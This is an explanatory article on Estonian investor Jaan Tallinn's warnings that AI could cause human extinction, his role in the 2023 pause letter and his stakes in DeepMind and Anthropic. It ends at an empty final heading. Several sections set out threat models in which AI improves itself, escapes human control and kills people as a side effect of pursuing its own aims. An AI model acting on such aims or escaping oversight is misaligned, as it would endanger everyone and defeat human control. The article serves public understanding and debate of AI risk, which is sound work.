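# Jaan Tallinn's Estonian-language interviews on the risk of human extinction from AI

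## Jaan Tallinn and the record of his Estonian interviews

Jaan Tallinn (born 1972) is an Estonian programmer, investor and philanthropist who helped build the calling service Skype. For more than a decade he has warned that artificial intelligence could end humanity. He was also an early investor in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic, and in 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause. By 2026 the Estonian press ranked him the richest person in the country, so Estonian outlets cover both his business and his warnings about AI.

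Far more of what Tallinn has said about AI is easily available in English than in Estonian. When this was written in December 2026, no interview he gave in Estonian was available to read, hear or watch, in the original or in translation. The available sources are Estonian, Russian and English items about him, most of which relay interviews he gave to foreign media.

### From Kazaa to existential risk

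Tallinn studied theoretical physics at the University of Tartu and graduated in 1996 with a thesis on crossing interstellar distances by warping spacetime. He had already founded Bluemoon with his schoolmates Ahti Heinla and Priit Kasesalu. Their game *Kosmonaut* (1989) was the first Estonian computer game to sell abroad, and it earned them 5,000 dollars. Ten years later Bluemoon was close to bankruptcy, and the three took remote jobs with the Swedish telecoms company Tele2, working on a web portal that failed.

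In that job they met Niklas Zennström and Janus Friis, both formerly of Tele2, who had Tallinn develop Kazaa, a program for copying files directly between users' computers, without a central store. Around 2003 Skype used the same peer-to-peer technique to carry voice calls. Tallinn sold his shares when eBay bought the company in 2005. News reports usually call him a co-founder of Skype. *Jaan Tallinn*, an undated biography on the site of the Future of Life Institute, which he helped to start, uses the more modest "founding engineer", as does *Tallinn, Jaan*, a short profile from CERN, the European physics laboratory.

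Tallinn turned his attention to the dangers of AI as his work at Skype was ending. He read the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who had been arguing that machines more capable than people would not share human aims unless someone found out how to make them do so. In 2019, Tallinn told the American outlet Vox, in English, that he had been struck by the idea that the human brain had so far been the main force shaping the future and that this era was coming to an end. He and Yudkowsky later met, and Tallinn talks about their first meeting in the Future of Life Institute's *Special*, an English-language podcast episode on the pause letter.

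Tallinn was speaking publicly on the subject by about 2010. In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, the transcript of a conversation at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, the moderator Nathan Labenz recalled first meeting Tallinn eight years earlier. At the time, Tallinn had recently finished with Skype and was speaking at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI.

In 2012 Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, and gave about 200,000 dollars to start it. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which later published the pause letter, and he sits on its board. In April 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, credited him with more than 1.6 million dollars in contributions, including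 matching funds that his gifts drew in.

According to the Future of Life Institute, he has also served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI, the European Commission's expert group on AI and the Estonian President's Academic Advisory Board.

### Three terms

An *existential risk* is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. The term therefore also covers a world in which people survive but can never again decide their own future. A catastrophe that kills millions would not count if the survivors could rebuild. The Estonian coverage of Tallinn in December 2026 was specifically about extinction.

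*Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. A program that beats every human at chess and can do nothing else does not qualify.

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, gave a very similar definition to Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR, in *Cambridge scientist*, saying that a model's aims should match those of its builders or its operators. He gave everyday examples, such as a model that does not produce dangerous or pornographic content. Builders and operators may want different things, however, and the definition does not require that anybody's aims be good. When Tallinn and others connect alignment with extinction, they mean the case of a superintelligence whose aims nobody managed to set, which is much harder than preventing offensive text.

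Estonian has two words for artificial intelligence. *Tehisintellekt* joins the prefix for "artificial" to the international word for intellect, and *tehisaru* joins it to *aru*, an old native word for reason or good sense. Both are in current use, so a search for only one will miss material. Tallinn's surname also makes searching harder because it is the name of Estonia's capital. Names change their endings in Estonian too, so "Jaan Tallinn's" is *Jaan Tallinna*, and a headline about something he has may read *Jaan Tallinnal*.

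### The Estonian outlets

ERR (Eesti Rahvusringhääling), Estonia's public broadcaster, runs the television channels ETV, ETV2 and the Russian-language ETV+, and radio stations including the talk station Vikerraadio. It also publishes written news in Estonian, Russian and English, including the English service ERR News and the Estonian-language science site Novaator. An interview with Tallinn could therefore be in any of several ERR archives, and a short written version may be much easier to find than the original broadcast.

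Postimees is a national daily that traces its history to 1857. Delfi is a large news portal from the same publishing group as the weekly Eesti Ekspress, which is known for long interviews and investigations. Geenius covers technology. Äripäev is the business daily. It has a radio station, an annual ranking of the richest Estonians, and a Russian-language sister site, Деловые ведомости (Delovye Vedomosti, roughly "Business Gazette").

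### What can be consulted

Tallinn's interviews in Estonian are easily confused with interviews he gave in English to Estonian bodies and with Estonian reports of what he told foreign media. Only the interviews in Estonian show how he explains the risk to an Estonian audience in his own language. No date, programme, interviewer or running time can be listed here for any such interview with ERR, Postimees, Delfi, Eesti Ekspress, Äripäev, Geenius or an Estonian podcast, because the sources were not accessible. This is not evidence that he has avoided the Estonian press, which would be odd for a man of his standing there.

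The only known English-language interview Tallinn gave to an Estonian organization was in 2018, to e-Estonia, which presents the country's digital state to foreigners. Its readers were mostly abroad, so the interview is no substitute for one with an Estonian newspaper.

The rest is coverage of him, and all of the dated items come from the last months of 2026.

| Date | Outlet | Language | What it is | Tallinn's part |
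|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | e-Estonia | English | Interview | Interviewed |
| 2026 | Äripäev radio | Estonian | Discussion of his wealth | Absent |
| 28 September 2026 | Деловые ведомости | Russian | Report of a Wall Street Journal article | Subject of the article |
| 5 December 2026 | ERR, as summarised by Daily Baltic | English summary | Report of a BBC interview | Reported at second hand |
| 5 December 2026 | Деловые ведомости | Russian | Paid article on his extinction warning | Briefly quoted in translation |

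Äripäev's radio programme *Jaan Tallinnal on potentsiaal jõuda maailma 100 rikkaima sekka. 2027. aastal* ("Jaan Tallinn has the potential to join the world's 100 richest. In 2027") is the item most likely to be mistaken for an interview, because it is in Estonian and carries his name and photograph. Tallinn does not take part in it. Ken Rohelaan and Raivo Sormunen, who compile the rich list, and the stock-market journalist Kaspar Viira discuss how large his fortune may become.

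Деловые ведомости's *WSJ о Яне Таллинне* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal profile of him shortly before Anthropic's expected stock-market listing. Its headline describes him as earning billions from a technology he fears. This is a journalist's summary of his position and should not be quoted as his own words.

The December items come from a BBC interview with Tallinn. Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026) is an English summary of ERR's report on that interview, so it is two steps removed from what Tallinn said. ERR's text has not been found, and it is unclear whether Daily Baltic worked from an Estonian or an English version.

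Retellings have already made it unclear how soon Tallinn thinks extinction could come. Daily Baltic reports that it could come "in the coming years", which could mean two years or ten. *Мрачное предупреждение Яана Таллинна* ("Jaan Tallinn's grim warning", Деловые ведомости, 2026) gives a much tighter phrase, "in the next couple of years", in quotation marks.

Accounts of his demand vary in the same way. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026), a report of the BBC interview for the technology site The Next Web, has a headline quoting Tallinn as saying of AI training that "that process needs to stop". Daily Baltic reports that he wants a moratorium on further training, with existing models still in use. The two accounts are consistent, but a reader who saw only the headline could think he wants AI switched off.

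If a few days of retelling can change one interview this much, his Estonian statements cannot safely be inferred from his English ones. He may give Estonian audiences the same timescale and odds that he gives the BBC, or he may be blunter or more guarded at home. For the same reason, it is unknown whether Estonian interviewers have pressed him on his investments, how he answered if they did, and whether his Estonian statements have changed over the years.

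Tallinn's English-language interviews are much better documented. The 2018 conversation has a named moderator, a lightly edited transcript and a video, and the Future of Life Institute podcast has a recording with a timed list of topics. Both are good evidence of what Tallinn thinks. In both, though, Labenz asked the questions, for listeners already interested in AI risk. An Estonian broadcaster speaking to the general public would have had to start with more basic questions.

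## His argument that AI could end humanity

This account draws on Tallinn's statements in English, and reports of them, from 2012 to December 2026, because no Estonian interview was available. Taken together, they argue roughly that humans shape the future because of their intelligence, and that AI will surpass it, which may happen quickly once AI builds AI. In Tallinn's view, nobody can yet guarantee that such systems will keep to human aims, and humanity will die out if people lose control of them.

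Tallinn has said outright that human minds have shaped the future and that AI is now helping to build AI. The safeguards he asks for suggest that he also doubts anyone can guarantee AI systems' aims, though he has not said so directly. He has said the least about how losing control of AI would lead to extinction.

### Why intelligence matters

eesti.ca's *Rise of the machines* (2012), published on a site for Estonians in Canada, reprints an interview that Tallinn gave in English to the Australian newspaper The Age. He argued there that technological progress driven by humans had largely taken over from evolution as the main force shaping the future. Natural selection needs many generations to change a species, while people can dam a river or wipe out a disease within one lifetime. Seven years later, talking to Vox, he gave the leading part to the human brain itself and said that its era was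 ending.

These claims differ slightly. Technology comes from brains, but also from schools, factories, money and millions of people working together, and a very clever person locked in a room changes nothing. One can therefore object that a very clever program would be just as harmless until somebody gave it access to those other resources. There is no record of an interviewer putting this objection to Tallinn, but he has discussed the subject in the Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021), which covers intelligence together with coordination between people and between institutions.

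In the same interview he describes the adoption of AI as a process of delegation, which answers the objection fairly well. A program does not have to escape confinement if companies and governments are already asking it to write their software. Each handover can make sense on its own because the machine is cheaper or better at that task, but people may find it hard to take the decisions back once they have lost the skill of making them.

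### AI that builds AI

In his BBC interview of December 2026, Tallinn relied heavily on the idea of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable successors that then do the same. According to Daily Baltic, he said AI's capabilities are growing exponentially because people increasingly use AI to create further capabilities, and he warned that models could begin improving themselves without human intervention. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, gives this as the main reason for his concern.

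"Exponentially" can be a fairly precise claim. Let C stand for the capability of AI, and suppose that progress gets faster as C grows, because AI does the research:

dC/dt = k·C^a

Here k sets the overall pace, and a is how strongly better AI speeds up the next improvement. If a = 1, growth is exponential and C doubles at regular intervals. If a is below 1, perhaps because researchers find the easy improvements first, each doubling takes longer than the last. If a is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the equation gives infinite capability after a finite time (in practice chips or electricity would run short first). Tallinn's word fits a = 1. People would have the least time to react if a were above 1. Estimates of a are very uncertain.

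In 2023 he argued from past progress instead. In *Jann Tallinn on the London Futurists Podcast*, Chace describes him inviting people to look at the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4, two OpenAI language models released four years apart, and then estimate a probability themselves. Another jump of that size would produce something far more capable, whoever did the research.

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

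Even if Claude instantly did the 26% of the work it leads, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74), because the other 74% would still take people as long as before. To get the acceleration Tallinn fears, AI's share would have to keep rising until people no longer slowed the research down.

InternetUA adds that current systems are not fully autonomous and that building the leading models still depends on people. The site gives no reply from Tallinn. The caveat is accurate for 2026, but Tallinn can accept it because his warning is about what happens if training continues. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave a similar warning in late November 2026 about systems that could improve themselves with almost no human involvement.

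### Keeping AI to human aims

In an undated question-and-answer with CogX, a British technology festival, Tallinn listed safeguards he thought had merit. One was requiring developers to prove that a risky training run is safe, either by formal mathematics or by fault-tree analysis. In a fault-tree analysis, engineers start from an accident, such as a reactor meltdown, and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. They can then estimate the chance of the accident from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves.

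Nobody can yet draw a complete tree of this kind for a large language model. Its behaviour comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the output scores well, rather than from developers designing each part. Researchers then have to work out what the system is aiming at, if anything. Tallinn also wanted humanity to keep the ability to shut AI down worldwide in an emergency. He probably would not ask for that if he thought developers could already make very capable systems reliably keep to human aims.

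One possible solution is to have AI supervise AI, which Tallinn and Labenz discussed in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 episode on the pause letter. But the supervisor has to be trustworthy too, and if it was trained in the same way, it may share the faults it is supposed to catch. It could still help if it tended to make different mistakes.

Tallinn's best-known opponent in 2023 was Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. Chace reports that people had called the debate a struggle between Jaan and Yann. LeCun rejected a claim by the Future of Life Institute's leadership that the risk from AI is orders of magnitude more serious than all other risks combined.

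Tallinn's argument doesn't depend on that claim. A modest chance of extinction from AI would justify a great deal of effort to prevent it, even if a pandemic were just as likely to cause extinction. In the Future of Life Institute's 2021 interview, he discussed AI alongside synthetic biology and dangers that nobody has thought of yet. To refute Tallinn's argument, LeCun would have to show that the risk from AI is itself very small.

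nra.lv's *Zinātnieki izskaitļojuši varbūtību, ar kādu mākslīgais intelekts varētu nogalināt visus cilvēkus* (2026), a Latvian report citing the BBC, describes a leading safety researcher at Anthropic who saw a more than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within the next decade. In ERR's *Dan Bogdanov* (2026), from Estonia the same month, the security researcher Dan Bogdanov dismissed talk of AI breaking into computer systems by itself as a smokescreen.

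### From lost control to extinction

*Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Tallinn telling the BBC that no government has realised "what is actually going to happen in the next few years" unless it acts. By this account, he expects human extinction within years if AI escapes human control. InternetUA also links loss of control to the death of humanity without explaining how one would lead to the other.

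People often lose control of things without dying, so the step from losing control of AI to human extinction needs an explanation. Yudkowsky, whose essays first drew Tallinn to the subject, argues that an AI could kill people through indifference. Humans have driven many species extinct by clearing land for farms, with no wish to harm them. An AI system pursuing its own aim would probably need energy and materials, while people need breathable air, farmland and a narrow range of temperatures. If the system could change those conditions and had no reason to protect them, people could die as a side effect. Tallinn may well hold this view, but the reports of his BBC interview are not evidence that he does.

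An objection to the short timescale is that AI depends on people. Data centres need power stations, chip factories and repair crews, so an AI that killed everyone would soon stop running. It would have a reason to keep people alive until machines could do those jobs.

Tallinn has also discussed AI that would no longer need to keep people alive. Manifold's *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*, a long podcast interview in English, turns to "self-sustaining AI scenarios" less than four minutes in, straight after the current level of risk. A self-sustaining AI can keep itself running without people. It would need to control machinery, mines and electricity, not just improve its own code. If Tallinn expects extinction within a few years, he presumably expects either such an AI by then or one reckless enough to destroy the people it depends on.

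Someone who doubts that AI would kill everyone can still accept the rest of the argument and conclude that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, since permanently losing control would be one even if people survived.

### One per cent for each model

In 2023 Tallinn said in English that he had not met anyone at an AI lab who put the risk of the next model "blowing up the planet" below 1%. Otto Barten and Joep Meindertsma brought the remark to a wider audience that July in a TIME magazine article arguing for an AI pause. Barten directs the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to inform public debate, and Meindertsma founded the campaign group PauseAI.

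A risk of 1% sounds small, but the labs keep training new models. If each generation carries a 1% risk, the chance of surviving one generation is 0.99 and the chance of surviving ten is 0.99^10. The total risk is therefore

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.096, or about 9.6%.

This assumes that the risk stays constant and that the generations are independent, so that surviving one tells nobody anything about the next. Other assumptions give very different totals, even when the risk for the first model is still 1%:

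| Assumption about ten generations | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1% each time, independently | 9.6% |
| An even chance that the risk is 0% every time or 2% every time | 9.1% |
| A 1% chance that the first model is fatal, and no danger after that | 1% |
| Risk rising by one percentage point a generation, from 1% to 10% | 43.5% |

Tallinn expects each generation of AI to be more capable and harder to control, so his argument fits best with a risk that rises with each generation. Someone who thinks labs learn from each model might expect the risk to fall instead, and the arithmetic doesn't show which view is right.

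The 1% figure is also weak evidence, because it comes from informal conversations and Tallinn did not say how many people he had asked or who they were. In one circulating version of the quotation, the words attributing the risk to a large-scale AI experiment are in square brackets, which means an editor added them, so the people he asked may not all have had the same event in mind.

He had unusually good access to AI companies. The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution* describes him as investing in them partly to have a say where he feared they might take too much risk. But lab employees who choose to discuss catastrophe with a well-known funder of safety work may be more worried than their colleagues. On the other hand, nobody he had met gave a figure below 1%, and some may have given much higher ones.

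The Anthropic researcher's 2026 estimate of a 10% risk over a decade is close to the simple total. If the risk is the same every year, it is about 1.05% a year, which nearly matches Tallinn's 1% per model if there is one new generation a year. This is weak confirmation at best, because both figures are opinions from a small community whose members talk to each other. The nra.lv headline says, in translation, that scientists have "calculated" the probability, but the article reports one researcher's warning.

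### How soon and how likely

Tallinn told CogX there was "a substantial chance" that humanity would destroy itself with AI over the next decade or two unless people developed it much more carefully. In December 2026, he talked to the BBC about a shorter period, the next few years. The newer statement sounds more urgent, but both can be true, and both depend on what people do.

Reports of the BBC interview differ in how they treat the condition. In Faisal's version Tallinn *expects* extinction if AI escapes control. In The Brussels Times' *Skype co-founder fears human exctinction due to AI* (2026), AI *could* lead to extinction unless governments act. The difference is easier to see when the risk is split into two parts (leaving aside people who use AI to kill on purpose):

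P(extinction) = P(lost control) × P(extinction, given lost control)

"Expects" refers only to the chance of extinction after control is lost. Someone who saw a 10% chance of losing control and a 90% chance of extinction after that would put the overall risk at 9%, and both reports would still describe that person correctly. Neither gives a figure from Tallinn for the chance of losing control, so readers cannot calculate an overall probability from his BBC warning.

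He seems to think governments can lower that chance. The Brussels Times reports that he cited the Trump administration's decision to block the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models as a sign of progress.

### Estonian and English framing

Without an Estonian interview to compare with the English ones, nobody can tell whether Tallinn changes his examples, vocabulary or stated odds for Estonian listeners, or whether he calls AI *tehisintellekt* or *tehisaru*.

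The closest thing to a bilingual text is the 2012 reprint on eesti.ca, which puts a sentence of Estonian above the English interview. The Estonian sentence introduces Tallinn as one of the founders of Skype and Kazaa, says he will be at Metsaülikool, an Estonian summer school in Canada, that August, and does not mention any danger. The English text calls him one of the "founding engineers" and immediately turns to the threat from intelligent machines. The contrast comes from editors writing for different readers, and Tallinn's own words appear only in English.

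In English, he has talked about Estonia's history. In a 2015 conversation with Edge, an American site for interviews with scientists and thinkers, he said people often ask him for the secret of the country's digital success. He found it hard to name a single cause, but cited the Institute of Cybernetics, a large Soviet-era research centre in Tallinn, as one factor. Scientists there worked on expert systems, an early form of AI that applies rules collected from specialists.

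His extinction argument does not depend on Estonia, its digital state or its national security. He told the BBC that no government had realised what was coming, which included Estonia's, but the reports do not show him singling it out. They mention Skype mainly to identify him.

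## The call for a pause and his investments in AI companies

There is no Estonian interview to draw on for the pause letter. Tallinn gave the fullest available explanation in English, on the American podcast The Cognitive Revolution in April 2023, a few weeks after the letter came out.

The Future of Life Institute wrote the letter in a hurry. Tallinn recalled discussing the situation with colleagues there on 21 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Well-known writers had just published alarmed articles about the race between AI companies, and people inside the labs were privately voicing the same worry. The institute wanted these people to see how many others shared it. Its earlier open letters had drawn about a thousand signatures at most, while this one drew tens of thousands within days.

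### Why six months, and why GPT-4

The six-month figure went in and out of successive drafts. It was finally kept because labs that refused a six-month pause, unlike an indefinite one, could not claim that they would have accepted a short pause. If the labs agreed, Tallinn said, the world would gain "confidence that we can pause".

Three years later he told the physicist Steve Hsu, on the Manifold podcast, that the deadline was meant to make it obvious that no pause was feasible without government intervention. Chace reports that Tallinn wanted a pause longer than six months, perhaps an indefinite one.

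A lab's refusal to pause is also hard to interpret. The lab might refuse because competitors would overtake it, which is what Tallinn wanted to expose, or because its managers thought the next model would be safe.

He has said less about why the line was at GPT-4. He told Hsu that the model was plainly a big deal and that society needed time to react. The choice also fits his view of where the danger lies. He calls the usual way of making language models "summon and tame", in which a company trains a model on a vast amount of text without knowing what will come out, then corrects its behaviour using people's feedback. He fears that one day a company will train a model that nobody can tame. GPT-4 was the strongest model anyone had released, so a line there ruled out stronger models while leaving existing products and smaller models alone. Very few companies would have to stop, and Tallinn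 put OpenAI, Google (with DeepMind) and Anthropic in the first tier.

He expected the pause itself to bring some benefit, since people would gain six months' experience of living with AI that could pass for human in conversation. He also wanted researchers to use the time to study how existing models work inside and to find ways of testing models during training instead of afterwards. The signatories also asked governments for measures including new AI regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, and more public money for safety research (Fortune, 2023).

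The host of The Cognitive Revolution asked Tallinn what would make him comfortable with resuming after a pause. Tallinn replied that the question was how much risk people would accept, and that zero risk was not a sensible target. He did not name an acceptable level.

### Four demands

Tallinn has backed four public demands that are easy to run together. In one of them, nobody would have to stop anything.

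| Demand | What would stop | For how long | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The labs, or governments if the labs did not act quickly |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Nothing | – | Nobody |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it | Not specified, though a prohibition implies governments |
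| BBC interview, December 2026 | Further training of AI models | No period reported | Governments |

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the extinction statement. The one-sentence statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it, and it did not require them to stop training AI models. A December 2023 biography lists Tallinn as co-founder of the Future of Life Institute and a member of the center's board.

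The Future of Life Institute initiated the superintelligence statement. The statement sets conditions for lifting the ban instead of the fixed period proposed in 2023, so the ban could last for decades. However, a lab could keep training as long as it claimed its next model would fall short of superintelligence, and people would have to agree on who decides whether it would.

In a BBC interview with Laura Kuenssberg, reported on 5 December 2026, Tallinn called for a halt to further AI training. According to Daily Baltic, he wanted people to use the time to prepare to take the next steps more cautiously and with greater awareness. The Brussels Times adds that he thought governments were becoming more aware of the danger but had done little about it.

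The reports of the interview mention no threshold of size or capability. Taken literally, his moratorium would cover a small university model as well as the next version of Claude. He may well have meant only the most capable systems, as he did in 2023.

### Objections to a pause

The objection Tallinn hears most is that China would carry on. In 2023 he told The Cognitive Revolution that China was not racing as hard as the American labs were racing each other, and that its government was much less willing to let a company release something uncontrollable. Half joking, he said a Chinese executive who did so might disappear. But he also said that international agreements on computing power, like those on nuclear weapons, would become increasingly important over two years or more. On that timeline, his reassurance about China no longer held by 2026. He then told Hsu that Chinese officials sound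 reasonable and say they are open to coordination, though he could not tell what they really intended.

Other states and criminal groups might ignore an agreement even if Washington and Beijing kept it. Chace reports that Tallinn answered this with an analogy: if a mass murderer were on the loose and your family were certain to die, you would still not kill them yourself. The analogy works only if the outcome is equally fatal whoever builds the system. Many people who want their own country or company to get there first believe that a careful developer would produce a safe AI and a careless one would not, so the analogy gives them no reason to change their minds.

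A more technical objection is that chip makers would keep producing during a pause, so labs would have a stock of unused computing power when it ended. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training runs grows fourfold a year. After a pause of t years, the first new run could be 4^t times as large:

- after six months, 4^0.5 = 2 times
- after three years, 4^3 = 64 times

Tallinn's worry is about models far stronger than anything people have learned to handle, and a 64-fold jump might produce one. The objection therefore hits the long pause he wants much harder than the short one he asked for. (The real figure would probably be smaller, because companies would order fewer chips if they could not train with them.)

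Tallinn largely accepts that cheaper hardware is a problem. When asked in 2023 how many organisations would be able to train a GPT-5-class model two years later if chips kept shipping, he guessed about a dozen, but admitted he was making the number up. He argues that without a pause, one of the big labs will destroy the world first, so humanity would face the problem of spreading hardware only if it survived the labs. A lasting limit on the size of training runs would also avoid the sudden jump, since there would be no date when everybody could start using their stored-up chips.

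On enforcement, Tallinn compares AI to nuclear weapons. Enriching uranium takes huge amounts of energy in a few conspicuous plants, while the enriched material is much harder to track. Likewise, the first and largest stage of training takes place in a few enormous data centres, while anyone can copy a finished model. He therefore thinks governments should step in at the data centres. In 2023, as Chace reports, Tallinn hoped the United States would register all AI labs and forbid models that needed more than 10^25 computing operations to train. He also accepted that military action might be necessary against a state or organisation that persisted in building the wrong kind of lab.

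The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so his cap would have prohibited training even GPT-4 again. But computing power has become a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Dina reports that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 operations, under five times the estimate for GPT-4, and they are far more capable.

Labs are now arguing about what else to measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that a cap on this measure alone would miss what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches skills such as coding by rewarding success. He said it would also push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks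 may be riskier. Anthropic has an obvious interest in how any limit is drawn, but Kaplan's point is also a problem for Tallinn's 2023 plan, because inspectors who watch only for giant first-stage runs could miss much of the progress.

Some people object to an indefinite pause because advanced AI might cure diseases or end poverty. Tallinn agrees that the future could be "unfathomably better" if humanity survives. In his view, a pause would only delay those benefits, while extinction would rule them out. He declined to tell Hsu his overall odds of catastrophe because he feared a self-fulfilling prophecy, but he said the chance would be about 80% if he stopped working on the problem. Someone who put the chance at 0.1% would give much more weight to the people who would die waiting for a cure.

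### What happened after 2023

No leading lab paused. Tallinn remembered Sam Altman of OpenAI saying that he appreciated the spirit of the letter and then adding a "but", though Tallinn had forgotten what came after it. Sundar Pichai of Google welcomed the discussion and said that governments would have to be involved. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Albergotti (2023), of the news site Semafor, that the company has a policy of not signing petitions. Albergotti (2023) reported in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* that by September companies and consumers had only sped up their adoption of AI.

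In the spring of 2026 Tallinn estimated that roughly a trillion dollars a year was being spent on AI infrastructure, energy and training, and under a billion on safety. For years he and the Future of Life Institute had tried to persuade legislators, but he told Hsu that this had not got far with the current US administration, so he now hopes to build enough public demand for rules that politicians will find it hard to ignore. He wants to do this by talking about extinction. Some of his allies would rather campaign on job losses, which the public finds easier to grasp, but he thinks solving related problems would not save anyone from extinction.

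Tallinn sees some progress. Anthropic had held back a very capable model called Mythos, which he called the first serious counterexample to his belief that companies will not restrain themselves. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had both called for some kind of slowdown at Davos that January. Neither company has stopped training models, and Tallinn doubts that either could do so alone, because a company that slows down drops out of the race while the others continue.

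### His stakes in DeepMind and Anthropic

Tallinn approached Hassabis at a conference and has known him since about 2011. He became one of DeepMind's early investors and later joined its board, before Google bought the company in 2014. He said that being an investor in DeepMind made it easier to get into other AI companies.

In 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. He turned down a board seat because he thought it would be a conflict of interest and would interfere with his work with groups such as the Future of Life Institute. In 2023, however, he described himself as a board observer, which normally means attending meetings without a vote.

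Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) gives an offer price of 83 dollars a share and a first-day close of 97.17 dollars, which valued the company at 1.27 trillion dollars. Faisal reports that Tallinn's holding is worth about 18 billion dollars, which would be about 1.4% of Anthropic at the first day's closing value. The 18 billion dollar figure is second-hand and depends on the share price. At the offer price, the same shares would have been worth about 15.4 billion dollars.

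### Influence from inside

Tallinn has said that he invested in companies doing fundamental AI research to influence what happens inside them, not to make money. He told founders that he was investing his own fortune and had no boss, so he would back them if they felt uneasy about, say, a defence contract, even if that meant less profit. He also wanted to take up room in funding rounds that less careful investors would otherwise fill, telling Albergotti in April 2023, "I want to displace money that doesn't care."

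In the same interview he said that "Plan A failed". He explained that the labs were worried in private but publicly avoided any step that would deal with the problem. He was disappointed that Anthropic and other labs he had funded did not sign the letter. He still thought Anthropic was the most safety-conscious of the leading companies and credited it with delaying its chatbot, Claude. But he believed the technology was moving so fast that even conscientious companies could no longer control it.

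His influence at Anthropic has since shrunk further. He told Hsu that as the company grew, each stakeholder had less of a voice, and that events there were hard to follow for someone who lives elsewhere. He played no direct part in the decision to hold back Mythos. He also said he does not think he can make any AI company do something it does not want to do. This leaves little of the original case for investing, except that his money went to people he considered more careful than the alternatives.

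### Do the investments bias his warnings?

Critics could argue that Tallinn's investments bias his warnings, or that they made AI more dangerous. His available answers to both charges are in English.

Tallinn took up the cause in 2009, before he had met Hassabis and 12 years before he invested in Anthropic. These dates are evidence against the simplest charge of bias, that a man with billions in Anthropic will say whatever raises its share price. Halting all training would also be a strange request to make on Anthropic's behalf, since its investors are paying for future models.

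Dina notes two subtler suspicions the BBC raised about the industry. Some people see calls for regulation as a way for the largest developers to protect their lead, and others see dire predictions as advertising. Tallinn's moratorium is open to the first suspicion. If existing models stayed in use and nobody could train new ones, Anthropic would keep selling some of the best models in the world, save a great deal of money on training and face no new competitors. That does not show Tallinn intended this result, and the pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have kept OpenAI in the lead.

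Tallinn has observed that leaders of AI labs gain from acknowledging the danger of AI whether or not they believe in it, because talented researchers take the danger seriously and prefer to work for someone who does too. He still thinks many of these leaders are sincere.

The better evidence of a conflict is that his investment in Anthropic stopped him from telling the public what he knew about the company, though not from condemning the AI race. In 2023 an interviewer on The Cognitive Revolution asked him about a leaked document in which Anthropic reportedly planned to raise about 5 billion dollars and build much larger models. He said he could not comment on its accuracy because he was an investor and board observer, but added that, if accurate, it was strong evidence of a race "that is going to get us killed".

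### Did the investments increase the danger?

Tallinn said in 2023 that he had always faced a dilemma in investing in AI companies because he did not want to speed them up, so he had tried to own just enough of each to have a voice. That he led Anthropic's 2021 funding round fits this poorly, since a lead investor usually sets the terms and gives others the confidence to join.

His argument that he displaced money from careless investors holds only if that money was available. If other investors would have funded Anthropic on the same terms, his involvement did little to speed up AI development. Otherwise, he helped create a competitor that might have started later or stayed smaller without him.

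In defence of Anthropic's approach, he says that safety researchers learn more from the newest models than from old ones, so a careful company has a reason to build them. But he also puts the chance that any one such training run destroys everything at between 1% and 50%. Suppose that two leading labs each do one run with a 3% risk. The total risk is

1 − 0.97² ≈ 5.9%.

If a third lab joins and also does a run, the total stays about the same only if the risk of every run falls to 2%:

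1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%.

On these made-up numbers, the newcomer would have to make its own and its rivals' training runs a third safer to keep the total risk from rising, and safer still if the extra competition led everyone to train more often. Anthropic's safety research may have done this, but nobody has measured it. Tallinn called the trade-off a genuine dilemma that people had not thought about enough.

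One of his remarks to Hsu suggests a drawback to his investments. He said that Hassabis had hoped for a while to build a comfortable lead at DeepMind, then stop and use the time to work on safety. The plan failed because OpenAI, and then Anthropic and xAI, entered the field, and none of them was far behind the others. Tallinn was explaining why no lab can slow down alone, not admitting fault, but he had helped to fund one of those three competitors. When an interviewer in the same conversation asked about safety money that ends up making AI more capable, he replied that "sign uncertainties are everywhere", meaning that it is often unclear whether an effort to help does good or harm.

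## How Estonian media and experts responded

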